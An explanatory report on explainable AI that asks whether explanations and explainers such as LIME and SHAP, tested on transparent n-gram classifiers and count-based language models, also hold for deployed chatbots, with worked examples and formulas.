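# Whether explanations that hold for simple interpretable models also hold for deployed chatbots

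## Explanations, interpretable models and chatbots: what is being compared

Explainable artificial intelligence is research that tries to explain why a computer model produced a particular output, such as flagging a review, refusing a loan or giving a certain answer. Researchers can check an explanation most easily when the model is simple enough for a person to see the reason for its output by reading the model itself. Most people now encounter AI as a chatbot, which computes its answers using billions of numbers that nobody can read in that way. Anyone deciding whether to believe an explanation of a chatbot therefore needs to know how much of the evidence from simple models still applies.

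In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, Qu, Guo and Wang (2025) trained a logistic regression on 800 genuine and 800 fake reviews of Chicago hotels. This kind of model adds up one weighted contribution per word and converts the total into a probability. Given the sentence "My husband and I had a wonderful experience at this luxury hotel in Chicago", such a classifier can list the five words that pushed the score furthest towards "fake", perhaps "Chicago", "luxury", "hotel", "husband" and "experience". The list is accurate because the score is the sum of these word contributions, and the classifier will produce the same list each time it is given the same review.

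Now suppose a user pastes the sentence into a chatbot and asks whether the review is genuine. The chatbot answers "probably fake". When the user asks why, it says that the reviewer praises the hotel in general terms and mentions no detail of the room. The reason is sensible, but the user has no sum to check it against, and asking again may produce a different reason or verdict.

Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, describe a traditional distinction between interpretable models, which people can understand without further processing, and complex models, which need a secondary method to explain them. This report calls the first kind, such as a linear regression or a small decision tree, a "transparent model" and the secondary method an "explainer". Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insisted that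 the label "interpretable" is itself open to test, which anyone can do by hand for the review classifier. Researchers had treated attention weights, which set how much a network draws on each input word, as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on them.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words or tokens, so "not good" is a 2-gram, and the classifier above used only 1-grams. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

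P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Early language models calculated each word's probability from only the few words just before it. Atakishiyev and colleagues explain that these models could not handle longer contexts because the number of word combinations to count grows exponentially with context length. The networks in today's chatbots process all the preceding text at once.

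To write an answer, the system draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. This is sampling. A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. If the network gives candidate token i a raw score zᵢ, then at temperature T

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

If "fake" has a probability of 0.70 and "genuine" 0.30 at T = 1, halving the temperature raises "fake" to about 0.84 and doubling it lowers "fake" to about 0.60. The network and the review are the same in all three cases.

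An explanation of a sampled answer is therefore a claim about what made that answer more likely. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had Google's open model Gemma-3-27B explain an animation script 30 times. The script contained a function with parameters named "max" and "min", and in 26 of the 30 responses the model misstated the range of numbers the function returns. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic, the error appeared once in 30 responses. The original names misled the model in the sense that they made the error much more likely, though a user who got one of the four correct responses would not have seen it.

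The network is only part of what a user talks to. After training it on huge amounts of text, developers usually train it further to follow instructions and suit human preferences. *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models* (Singh, Inala and colleagues, 2024) describes this stage, called post-training, as standard practice. The provider then puts standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's words. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the Claude apps do this at the start of every conversation, and the company revises the text periodically, but the revisions do not apply to the API, which programmers use to call the model directly. An experimenter who tests an explanation through the API is therefore testing a system with different instructions from the one in the app. The experimenter cannot simply copy the app's instructions, because Anthropic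 publishes one version, used in some chats with web search turned off, and keeps the others private.

System prompts can directly affect the explanations a chatbot gives. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) compared the prompts for two successive models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and found a new rule that Claude should give only a high-level summary when asked to explain something, unless the person requests depth. Willison also tracks prompt changes within a single model. Haiku 4.5 received a new prompt in January 2026, three months after its first, but its name stayed the same, so users would see no sign of the change.

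The rest of the input grows with the conversation. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* describes each turn as taking in the whole earlier conversation plus the new message. So when the user types "why?", the model generates new text from a transcript that already contains its verdict. The input also includes any web pages the chatbot has fetched. The model receives a photograph as numbers that don't correspond to any word, and an n-gram list has no entry for it.

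Many current models also write at length before the visible answer. The programmer Armin Ronacher points out that this reasoning is ordinary text, which the software routes into a separate stream. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* gives a range from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands. OpenAI offers developers a summary of the reasoning but not the text itself, and Anthropic likewise hides the text by default on its Claude 5 and later models. In an example conversation from OpenAI, the system discards the reasoning between turns, so a model then asked "why?" answers without the text that led up to its verdict. Anthropic instead has API users send earlier reasoning back in encrypted form.

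### Three forms of explanation

A fact-checking example from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) can illustrate all the common forms of explanation. The claim is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. According to the evidence, they took place in Los Angeles County, California, and the model classifies the claim as supported.

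A highlight explanation marks the parts of the input that influenced the output. It is an attribution because it gives each token a score for its influence. The top tokens here might be "Rodney", "California" and "USA". Single words miss the connection the verdict depends on, so some methods instead score pairs of phrases, such as "the most populous county in the USA" and "Los Angeles County". The review classifier's list is also a highlight explanation. It is called a ranked n-gram attribution because it orders words and longer word sequences by influence.

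A free-text reason is a sentence such as "The riots took place in Los Angeles County, which has more people than any other county." It can include facts that are not in the input. In step-by-step reasoning, or chain of thought, the model writes out where the riots happened, which county that is and how it ranks by population, and then gives its verdict.

When a chatbot explains its answer, the order of writing matters more than the style. If a user asks for a reason z after the model has responded to input x with answer y, the model has drawn y from p(y | x) and then draws z from p(z | x, y). The reason cannot have influenced the answer because the model wrote it afterwards. With step-by-step reasoning r, the model draws r from p(r | x) and then y from p(y | x, r). The reasoning is then an input to the answer, but the formula does not show that the answer depended on it in the way a reader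 would suppose. Both z and r are self-explanations, a model's own statements of why it gave an answer, and experiments are needed to determine how far to believe them.

### Faithful, plausible, simulatable, useful

The standard reference for judging any of these forms is Jacovi and Goldberg, who argued that researchers kept confusing two existing terms, faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what actually produced the output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to people. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a reason, and takes the reason to be the model's own. If the reason is persuasive but false, the judge may be worse off than with no reason. Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that researchers should not ask people whether an explanation looks faithful, because anyone who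 could tell would already understand the model.

Simulatability is how well someone who has the explanation can predict the model's answers to related inputs. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) measures it as the gain in a predictor's accuracy when the explanation is added. The predictor, another language model, guesses how the model under study will answer a second question about a passage, once without the explanation of its first answer and once with it. Across three models, naming the most influential token changed the share of exactly correct guesses by between −1.1 and +0.6 percentage points. Quoting the most influential sentence added 10 to 17 points, and step-by-step reasoning added 18 to 24. When a language model rewrote the attributions in smoother prose, the gain was only about 2 points, so fluency does not explain the larger gains.

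Usefulness is whether the explanation helps a person do something, such as catch a fake review or reject a wrong answer.

An explanation can have any one of these four properties without the others. A complete record of every multiplication inside a chatbot would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could find it convincing, predict from it or use it. The judge's false reason is plausible but has none of the other three properties. A table of the model's answers to twenty follow-up questions would let anyone predict those answers, but it wouldn't show how the model reached them or help anyone decide whether they are right. A program imagined by Jacovi and Goldberg would be useful only. It highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with it because the type of highlight reveals whether the model is correct,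 but every highlight misrepresents what the model relied on.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) cites a view that separates the four less sharply, treating simulatability as a special case of faithfulness. The table of answers counts against that view, and so does a check that Hong and Roth ran. They gave the predictor Llama's reasoning and asked it to predict other models' behavior. The reasoning still improved its predictions by 18 points, compared with 24 for Llama itself. Most of the help seems to have come from information about the passage, which would help predict the answers of any competent reader.

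Real explanations usually have some of these qualities and lack others. The word "Chicago" does affect the review classifier's score, and knowing this would help someone predict how the score changes when the word is removed. But all eight participants in a laboratory study by Qu and colleagues were confused when they saw only the highlighted words, and several invented reasons for them. An explanation can also look wrong but be right. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) studied a similar case in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* The word "problems" counts towards a favourable review, plausibly because satisfied customers write "no problems".

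### What might carry over

Four things could carry over from a transparent model to a chatbot: the explanation itself, the explainer that produced it, the test of faithfulness, and the finding about users. Evidence that one carries over is not evidence that another does, so the following sections take them in turn.

The explanation itself is the least likely to carry over. The word "Chicago" predicts fake reviews of Chicago hotels, but in reviews of hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles, the names of those cities predicted fakes. When Qu and colleagues tested the word-based classifier, it scored 0.88 on held-back Chicago reviews and 0.70 on the other cities, measured by F1, which combines missed fakes with false alarms. If the list of predictive words does not hold in other cities, there is little reason to expect it to describe a chatbot. Four commercial language models of 2025, asked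 to sort the same Chicago reviews without guidance, were right only 55 to 67 per cent of the time, so they were evidently not making the classifier's calculation. One way round this is to fit a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the chatbot, and take the list from that. The list can then be trusted only as far as the surrogate's outputs match the chatbot's, a property called fidelity.

A method for producing explanations might work on many models even if no particular explanation holds across them, but at least one test of this has been discouraging. Karvonen and colleagues studied three tools that read a network's internal activity and turn it into words or labelled features. All three had helped investigators uncover quirks that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. The new task was to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a behaviour that had arisen naturally,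 mostly in real user conversations. For both models studied, and with predictors from three companies, none of the tools led to better predictions than reading the conversation alone. The researchers did not test tools that alter a network's activity, because such a tool could come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict.

Tests of faithfulness are harder to check on a chatbot than on a simple model. A common test deletes the words that an explanation ranks highest and checks whether the output changes. On the review classifier, a researcher can check both the explanation and the test, because they can calculate the effect of each deletion in advance. On a chatbot, the deletion may leave a broken sentence unlike anything in normal use, and the researcher has no known answer to compare the result with. Sun found that training a model to do better on one measure of faithful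 step-by-step reasoning did not reliably improve its scores on others, which suggests that the measures do not all track the same property.

Findings about users depend on what those users were shown. In an experiment with 220 participants, Qu and colleagues found that people who saw general patterns, such as the habit of naming the hotel and city in full, became better at spotting fake reviews without help than people who saw only the predictive words. Language models had proposed the patterns, and the researchers had tested them against the data. The participants saw a fixed display, whereas a chatbot user chooses the next question and may get a different answer than another user would. Even in older studies, explanations ranged from completely unhelpful to very useful, according to a meta-analysis that Singh and colleagues cite.

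## Building a text classifier whose ranked n-grams are its true explanation

To test whether an explainer works, a researcher needs at least one model whose explanation is already known for certain. For text, the simplest such model is a linear classifier over n-grams. It is the same kind of logistic regression that Qu and colleagues trained on hotel reviews, extended from single words to short word sequences.

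### From reviews to a ranked list

The builder first chooses n. With single words only, the classifier treats the "no" and "problems" in "no problems" as unrelated. Adding 2-grams gives the phrase its own weight, but a 100-word review then has up to 199 entries instead of 100, and most of the new entries appear in very few other reviews.

The builder then lists the n-grams in the training reviews and turns each review into a row of numbers, one per n-gram, which are the classifier's inputs. Each number may be a 1 or 0 showing whether the n-gram is present, a count, or a TF-IDF value, which is high for an n-gram that is frequent in the review but rare in the collection. Fitting software finds the weights that make the correct labels most probable, usually with a penalty on large weights because the n-grams can easily outnumber the reviews.

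The fitted classifier scores a review with the formula

log(p / (1 − p)) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_M x_M

where p is the probability that the review is fake, xⱼ is the value of n-gram j and wⱼ is its weight. The left-hand side is called the log-odds. The intercept w₀ is the score of a review that contains none of the listed n-grams. Each n-gram contributes wⱼxⱼ, and sorting these products by size gives the ranked n-gram attribution.

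Infinitely many sets of numbers add up to the same score, but Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021) argue in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* that this set is the true one because only it consists of the terms the model adds together.

Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, built a classifier of this type from 1,600 Chicago hotel reviews, using a linear support vector machine, which also scores a text by a weighted sum of its words. They trained it on 80 per cent of the reviews, and it classified 87 per cent of the remaining 320 correctly. For a study of whether highlights help people, they highlighted the ten words with the largest weights in each review. They did not show whether each weight was positive or negative, because that would have revealed the classifier's verdict.

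Some similar-looking n-gram lists come from a separate explainer rather than from the classifier's own weights. *Pedagogy-in-the-Loop* (Jabe, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that rates AI tutors' replies as good or poor and displays the n-grams that mattered most. It feeds TF-IDF values into XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and so has no single weight for each n-gram. The list is therefore only as good as the explainer that produced it. The system also adds 0.15 to the probability of "good" for each stock phrase, such as "good try" or "step by step", up to a total of 0.5. This part is transparent, because a user can check it by counting the phrases.

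### A worked example

In this example, with an invented review and weights, the review reads, "My husband and I had a room on a high floor in Chicago, in a great location." The classifier has an intercept of −0.2, and only five n-grams have nonzero weights: "chicago" +1.1, "floor" −0.9, "my husband" +0.6, "great location" −0.4 and "great" +0.3. Each n-gram has a value of 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. The negative weight for "floor" is realistic, since Lai and Tan note that fake reviews tend to be less specific about the layout of a place.

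The log-odds are −0.2 + 1.1 − 0.9 + 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.5, which is a probability of 0.62 that the review is fake. Deleting "Chicago" lowers the log-odds to −0.6 and the probability to 0.35. The list gives the change in log-odds exactly, but the change in probability also depends on the rest of the review. If the log-odds had been 4, the same deletion would have lowered the probability only from 0.98 to 0.95.

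Deleting the word "great" removes two features, "great" and "great location", which raises the log-odds to 0.6 and the probability to 0.65. The word therefore counts against the verdict "fake", although its own weight is positive. Deleting "location" instead removes only the 2-gram and raises the log-odds to 0.9. Deleting both words raises them to only 0.6, less than deleting "location" alone does. The effects of individual words therefore can't simply be summed, even though the classifier sums the effects of n-grams. This matters later because most explainers for text score words.

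### What the ranking is compared with

Even when all the weights are visible, the ranking depends on how the n-grams are scored. The simplest alternative is to rank them by weight alone, which describes the classifier in general, so "chicago" comes first whether or not the review mentions Chicago. Multiplying each weight by the n-gram's value in a review gives a ranking specific to that review. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) derives both rankings for linear models from a single general definition, and a choice within that definition determines which one results.

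Ranking by weight times value also contains a hidden comparison. It measures each n-gram's effect relative to a text in which the n-gram is absent. One could instead compare the review with an average review, as a method called the Shapley value commonly does. For a linear model whose features are independent of one another, Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give it as

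φⱼ = wⱼ (xⱼ − average of xⱼ)

Suppose "chicago" appears in 70 per cent of all reviews and "my husband" in 5 per cent. Then "chicago" scores 1.1 × (1 − 0.70) = 0.33 and "my husband" scores 0.6 × (1 − 0.05) = 0.57, so their order reverses. Both rankings are correct. "Chicago" adds more to the review's score, but it explains less of why this review scores higher than others, because most reviews contain it.

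The average baseline also gives scores to n-grams that are missing from the text. A review that never mentions Chicago gets a score of 1.1 × (0 − 0.70) = −0.77 for "Chicago", which would put the word near the top of the list even though it isn't in the review. With an empty text as the baseline, that score is zero. *BALANCE* (2023) cites a proof that almost all the usual attribution methods for neural networks return exact Shapley values on a linear model with a zero baseline. Agreement between two explainers on such a model may therefore show only that both used the same baseline.

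The formula above holds only for independent features. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proves the formula by showing that, under independence, learning the value of feature j changes the expected score by the same amount whatever else is known. N-grams are rarely independent. For example, any review that contains "my husband" also contains "husband". Suppose that every review in this collection that contains "husband" also contains "my husband", and that the classifier gives "husband" a weight of zero. Knowing that a review contains one is then enough to know that it contains the other. A Shapley value that takes this into account divides the 0.57 equally between them, so "husband" receives 0.285 even though the classifier doesn't use it. In *Feature Importance* (2023), even a highly symmetrical linear model has Shapley values that depend in a complicated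 way on how the features occur together.

Correlation between n-grams also affects the weights. If "husband" and "my husband" always occur together, the classifier gives every review the same score whether their weights are 0 and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, or 0.6 and 0. A penalty on squared weights selects the even split, and "my husband" drops from third place in the invented list to a tie for last. Each list is true of its own classifier, and the two classifiers are equally accurate. A ranked n-gram attribution can therefore explain one fitted model perfectly and still be a poor guide to what distinguishes fake reviews in general.

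### How LIME works

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) needs no access to a model's weights. It changes the input many times, records the model's scores and fits a linear surrogate to them. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes the standard version for text.

For a review with d distinct words, LIME picks a whole number from 1 to d at random and deletes that many randomly chosen words, wherever they occur. It sends the shortened review to the model and records the score. By default it does this 5,000 times. It then gives each shortened review a weight that depends on the share t of distinct words deleted:

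weight = exp(−(1 − √(1 − t))² / 2ν²)

The bandwidth ν is 0.25 by default. At that value, a review that has lost a tenth of its words has a weight of 0.98, one that has lost half has a weight of 0.50, and one that has lost nine tenths has a weight of 0.02. Finally, LIME fits a linear regression that uses the presence or absence of each word to predict the score, and the coefficients are the explanation.

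If a classifier uses only single words and records only whether each is present, its log-odds are a weighted sum of the words present. LIME's surrogate model has the same form, so LIME should recover each word's contribution almost exactly. TF-IDF complicates this because the standard version rescales each text's values so that their squares add up to one. Deleting a word therefore changes the contributions of the remaining words. In a text with four equally important words, for example, each has a value of 0.50, and deleting one raises the others to 0.58.

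Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME still preserves the ranking for a linear model, because each word's coefficient is about 1.36 times the product of its weight and its TF-IDF value, and that factor is the same for every word. The derivation assumes that the bandwidth is very large and that no single word dominates the text. In 100 runs at the default settings on a text with 29 distinct words, the coefficients closely matched the prediction.

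However, in one of their examples, the coefficient for "came" was negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2, and they knew of no principled way to choose the bandwidth. The invented review shows how such a reversal can happen. A very small bandwidth gives nearly all the weight to texts with one word missing, so the coefficient for "great" approaches −0.1, its effect when no other word is missing. With a very large bandwidth, many of the texts with substantial weight are also missing "location". In those texts "great" contributes its own +0.3, and in a long review its coefficient approaches +0.1.

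Mardaoui and Garreau also proved that LIME's coefficients converge as the number of samples grows, but the number of samples needed to guarantee this rises with the ninth power of the number of distinct words. Far fewer can be enough in practice, as the 29-word text showed, but the guarantee is of little use for a long text.

### How SHAP works

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, is Lundberg and Lee's method. It uses the Shapley value, which game theorists devised to divide a team's winnings among its members. Let v(S) be the model's score when only the features in the set S are available. If F is the set of all features, then feature j receives

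φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain j. This is the same as adding the features one at a time in every possible order and averaging the change when j arrives.

In the invented review, with an empty text as the baseline, "great" raises the log-odds by 0.3 if it is added before "location". If it is added after, it also completes the 2-gram, and the change is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. Each case makes up half of the orders, so the Shapley value of "great" is the average, +0.1. The table compares the Shapley values with the drop in log-odds when a single word is deleted from the full review.

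| Word | Fall in log-odds when deleted | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago | +1.1 | +1.1 |
| floor | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| my | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| husband | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| location | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| great | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Total | +0.9 | +0.7 |

The Shapley values add up to 0.7, the difference between the review's log-odds of 0.5 and the intercept of −0.2. The deletion effects don't, because they count "my husband" and "great location" twice. "Great" also has opposite signs in the two columns. Lundberg and Lee showed that only the Shapley value combines three properties: the scores add up to the output, missing features score zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature's effect grows or stays the same. Someone who wants those properties has a reason to prefer the right-hand column, but the left-hand column is needed to find out what will happen if the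 reviewer leaves out "great".

The exact calculation covers every subset of the features, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that it is intractable in general. A review with 30 distinct words has more than a billion subsets. Lundberg and Lee's approximation, Kernel SHAP, therefore uses a sample of them and fits a weighted linear regression, just as LIME does. If s of the M words are present, the weight is

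(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ]

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from M. For a five-word text this is 0.2 when one or four words are present and 0.067 when two or three are. Kernel SHAP thus gives a nearly empty text as much influence as a nearly complete one, whereas LIME almost ignores it. The formula becomes infinite for the empty text and the complete one, which forces the scores to add up exactly.

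### Testing an explainer on the classifier

"The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself", Lundberg and Lee wrote, and nobody needs LIME or SHAP to understand the review classifier. The researcher runs them on it to test them. For each held-back review, she calculates the true contributions from the weights, runs the explainer as if the weights were hidden, and compares the two lists.

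The comparison is fair only if both lists measure the same quantity. The explainer should be run on the classifier's log-odds, because the contributions do not add up to the probability. Its baseline should match the one used for the true contributions. Since LIME and SHAP usually score words, the researcher should either start with a classifier that uses only 1-grams or calculate the correct score for each word, as in the table.

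A common measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order and −1 if one reverses the other. *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?* (Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2023) illustrates why the choice of measure matters. Suppose three features have true contributions of 0.32, 0.20 and 0.42, and an explainer returns 0.21, 0.30 and 0.12. The order is reversed, so the rank correlation is −1, but cosine similarity, another common measure, is 0.81, which would suggest fairly good agreement.

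Most words in a review have weights near zero, so rank correlation can penalize an explainer for random differences in their order that mislead no one. Top-k overlap avoids this by comparing only the k highest-ranked entries. If the true top three are "chicago", "floor" and "my husband" and the explainer returns "chicago", "my husband" and "great", the overlap is two out of three. Signs need a separate check, because researchers often rank by absolute size, and an explainer that reversed every sign would then get a perfect score.

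The researcher should repeat the test with different numbers of altered texts per explanation, such as 50, 500 and 5,000, and run it several times at each setting with different random draws. If the lists vary between runs but converge on the correct list as the number grows, the only problem was too few samples. If they converge on a wrong list, the problem is in the method or the comparison.

A 2023 study by Rahnama and colleagues ran a large test of this kind on tabular data, not text, using 40 datasets and 5,000 samples for each explanation. On linear regressions, the average rank correlation with the true contributions was 0.885 for LIME and 0.92 for SHAP. On logistic regressions, it was only 0.258 and 0.212. The researchers concluded that neither method could be trusted for high-stakes classification in its current form. They suggested that the explainers might have done poorly because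 they fit straight lines to probabilities, but this is unlikely because the researchers had supplied log-odds.

The published figures for each dataset suggest another cause. On the six of 20 classification datasets that contained only numerical columns, LIME averaged 0.84 and SHAP 0.68 for logistic regression. On the other 14, which also had categorical columns, both averaged about 0.01. The researchers had rescaled the numerical columns to have an average of zero, so weight times value was the same as weight times (value minus average). They had coded the categories as ones and zeros, whose average is not zero, so the two differed. Much of the apparent failure may therefore be a mismatch of baselines, like the one that reversed "chicago" and "my husband". The mismatch cannot explain all of it, because on one purely numerical dataset, of spam emails, LIME scored 0.86 and SHAP only 0.22. The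 baseline problem is directly relevant to text, because n-gram features are usually ones and zeros too.

Other details also changed the results. The earlier version of the study tested the same 20 datasets and reported averages of 0.497 and 0.396 for logistic regression. Using more samples generally helped up to 5,000, but accuracy fell sharply at 7,000 on two datasets. A low score is therefore a reason to check the setup for mistakes before rejecting the explainer.

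Such mistakes do not account for every failure. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* tested LIME, SHAP and three other explainers on thousands of artificial tasks and several real ones, and all five eventually failed. It used models with an additive structure, from which the correct answers could be derived.

### What a pass or a failure shows

If an explainer fails on the review classifier, and the researcher has ruled out a mismatched question and too few samples, the failure is strong evidence against the explainer. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Rahnama, 2023) explains why such evidence is hard to get elsewhere. If LIME attributes an image classifier's "bird" label to the bird's body, and the classifier still outputs "bird" after a researcher blanks out the body, LIME may have been wrong, or the classifier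 may have responded strangely to a picture unlike any it was trained on. The review classifier avoids this ambiguity because its correct response to every deletion is known. An explainer that gets a simple sum wrong could in principle do better on a complicated network, but there is no good reason to expect it.

Success shows only that the explainer works where effects add up and deletion is harmless. *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions* (2023) introduced an explainer called FRED and also checked it first on linear TF-IDF models, pointing out that replacing a word with an unknown token in those models is the same as removing it. A chatbot, however, may react to the broken sentence that deletion leaves.

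Explainers that agree on a linear model can disagree on a model whose effects aren't additive. Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, compared four ways of summarising a model as a sum of separate effects, including one based on Shapley values, and found that they represented the non-additive parts differently. Those parts can also make an individual method misleading. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, proved that for some classifiers the Shapley value ranks features that are irrelevant to a prediction above features that are relevant to it. An explainer that calculated Shapley values perfectly would pass every test on a 1-gram classifier and still rank features wrongly on those classifiers.

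A researcher can begin to examine this by adding 2-grams to the transparent classifier, which makes the effects of words interact, as with "great" and "location", but keeps every weight readable. An explainer that ranks single words correctly on the 1-gram version can then be tested on reviews in which one word's effect depends on its neighbour.

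## Measuring how much of a language model's behaviour a transparent model reproduces

The review classifier gives one score to a finished text, whereas a chatbot writes text one token at a time. The closest transparent equivalent of a chatbot is therefore a model that predicts the next word, most simply by counting how often each word follows the words before it. If such a model made the same predictions as a chatbot, its counts might also explain the chatbot's answers.

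### Predicting the next word from counts

An n-gram language model takes the last n − 1 words and looks up which words came next wherever that sequence occurs in its training text:

P(next word | context) = count(context + next word) / count(context)

Suppose the training text is five short sentences: "the room was clean" twice, "the room was small" once and "the lobby was small" twice.

| Context | Times "clean" came next | Times "small" came next | Probability of "clean" |
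|---|---|---|---|
| room was | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| lobby was | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| was | 2 | 3 | 0.40 |

After "the room was", a 3-gram model uses the last two words and its top prediction is "clean", while a 2-gram model uses only "was" and its top prediction is "small". The explanation is complete in both cases because anyone can look up the row of counts behind the prediction and the training sentences those counts came from.

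The 3-gram model has no row for "pool was". To continue "the pool was", it can back off to the shorter context "was", which gives "small" a probability of 0.60. A related problem is that the table gives "clean" a probability of zero after "lobby was", although "the lobby was clean" is a valid sentence, because the training text doesn't contain it. One remedy is smoothing, which adds a small constant to every count. If "small" and "clean" are the only possible next words and the constant is 1, the probability of "clean" after "lobby was" rises from 0 to 0.25.

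Older n-gram models rarely used more than five words because longer sequences need much larger tables. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) estimated that the 5-gram table for a text of 1.4 trillion tokens would take up 28 terabytes. They avoided building a table by sorting every position in the text by the words that follow it, so that all occurrences of a sequence are side by side and quick to count. Their "∞-gram" model predicts the next token from the longest ending of the prompt that occurs in the training text. On unseen human-written documents, it gave the correct next token a probability above one half for 47 per cent of tokens, compared with 29 per cent for a 5-gram model.

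### Choosing the rule after seeing the answer

*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) measured how well one can predict the behaviour of transformers, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. This is a different task from predicting human text. The main test used a small transformer with 160 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories that GPT-4 wrote.

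Nguyen built a set of rules from counts in the same stories. Each rule takes up to seven of the most recent tokens and keeps each one, drops it, or replaces it with a blank that any token can fill. With the context "the room was" and the five sentences above, keeping every word makes "clean" the top prediction. Replacing "room" with a blank also brings in the sentences about the lobby, and the top prediction becomes "small". Dropping "room" leaves "the was", which never occurs. With seven tokens there are several hundred such rules.

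For each context, Nguyen compared the predictions of all the rules with the transformer's and selected the closest rule. One measure of closeness was the total variation distance between two sets of probabilities p and q:

d(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(w) − q(w)|

where the sum runs over every word w. The distance is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if they have no possible word in common. After "room was", the 3-gram and 2-gram predictions in the table are 0.27 apart.

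The selected rule and the transformer had the same top prediction for 79 per cent of tokens in the stories. With a larger transformer trained on Wikipedia, the figure was 68 per cent. Both figures come from comparing rules by their largest difference from the transformer on any single word. Comparing them by total variation distance gave 78 and 65 per cent.

These are high figures for such simple rules, but the procedure uses the transformer's output to pick the rule. In the toy table, one rule predicts "clean" after "the room was" and another predicts "small", so one of the rules will match the transformer whichever of these words it predicts. When Nguyen used a single backoff rule, fixed in advance, agreement fell to 57 per cent on the stories and 44 per cent on Wikipedia.

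Part of that difference comes from being able to choose a rule to suit each answer. One of Nguyen's smaller rule sets used only unbroken sequences of recent tokens, as the backoff rule does, but let their length vary from answer to answer. That alone raised agreement on the stories from 57 to 66 per cent. The rest of the rise came from rules with dropped or blank tokens, which may describe the transformer better or may only offer more chances of a match. Nguyen guarded against the most trivial matches by comparing all the probabilities as well as the top word. The average distance fell from 0.47 for the fixed rule to 0.27 for the full rule set, so the larger set gives a closer description.

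Nguyen called the rules descriptions rather than explanations, because an explanation would have to predict in advance which rule applies. A researcher could try to meet that standard by training a selector to choose a rule from the context alone, then testing its choices on new text. Nguyen also compared five copies of the transformer, trained on the same stories in different orders, and found that the predictions that varied least across copies tended to be close to those of some rule. Low variation is therefore a clue to where rules fit, but outsiders cannot measure it for a commercial chatbot because they would have to train the chatbot several times.

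Chatbots also pose a problem that the stories did not. If the system prompt changes from "answer in English" to "answer in French", the first word of the answer will change even though the seven tokens just before it are the same. A researcher who selects rules after seeing the answers might match both by picking a different rule for each. The agreement score would then be high, although neither rule uses the instruction that changed the answer.

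Longer contexts help with this only if the training text contains the same long sequence. Results from the ∞-gram model are also evidence that counting and neural prediction differ. Liu, Min and colleagues found that it predicted more than 20 per cent of the tokens in human text to which Meta's Llama 2 models had given very little probability. Mixing its predictions with those of neural models reduced perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, by up to 73 per cent, which would not have happened if their predictions had been identical.

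In the same study, text that Llama 2 generated by always taking the most probable token agreed with the ∞-gram model more often than text it generated by sampling. A chatbot's measured agreement therefore depends partly on its temperature setting.

### From the same output to the same mechanism

Two models can give the same answers for different reasons, as the two review classifiers with different weights for "husband" and "my husband" did. So researchers have to examine a transformer's internal computations to show that it counts n-grams. They have done this mainly for counting n-grams within the prompt, which is different from recalling counts from the training text.

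Akyürek, Wang and colleagues studied this skill with artificial languages in *In-Context Language Learning* (2024). Each language came from a randomly generated machine with 4 to 12 states, which emits a symbol at each step as it moves between them. A prompt contained 10 to 20 strings from one language, and the transformer had to predict each next symbol. The test languages were new, so the transformer could work out their particular patterns only from the prompt.

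The researchers then measured the total variation distance between a 12-layer transformer's predictions and those of several simpler methods. The closest, at 0.16, was a model that combined the frequencies of single symbols, 2-grams and 3-grams with learned weights. A 3-gram model that counted within the prompt was 0.21 away, a standard algorithm for reconstructing the hidden machine was 0.31 away, and the true probabilities were 0.36 away.

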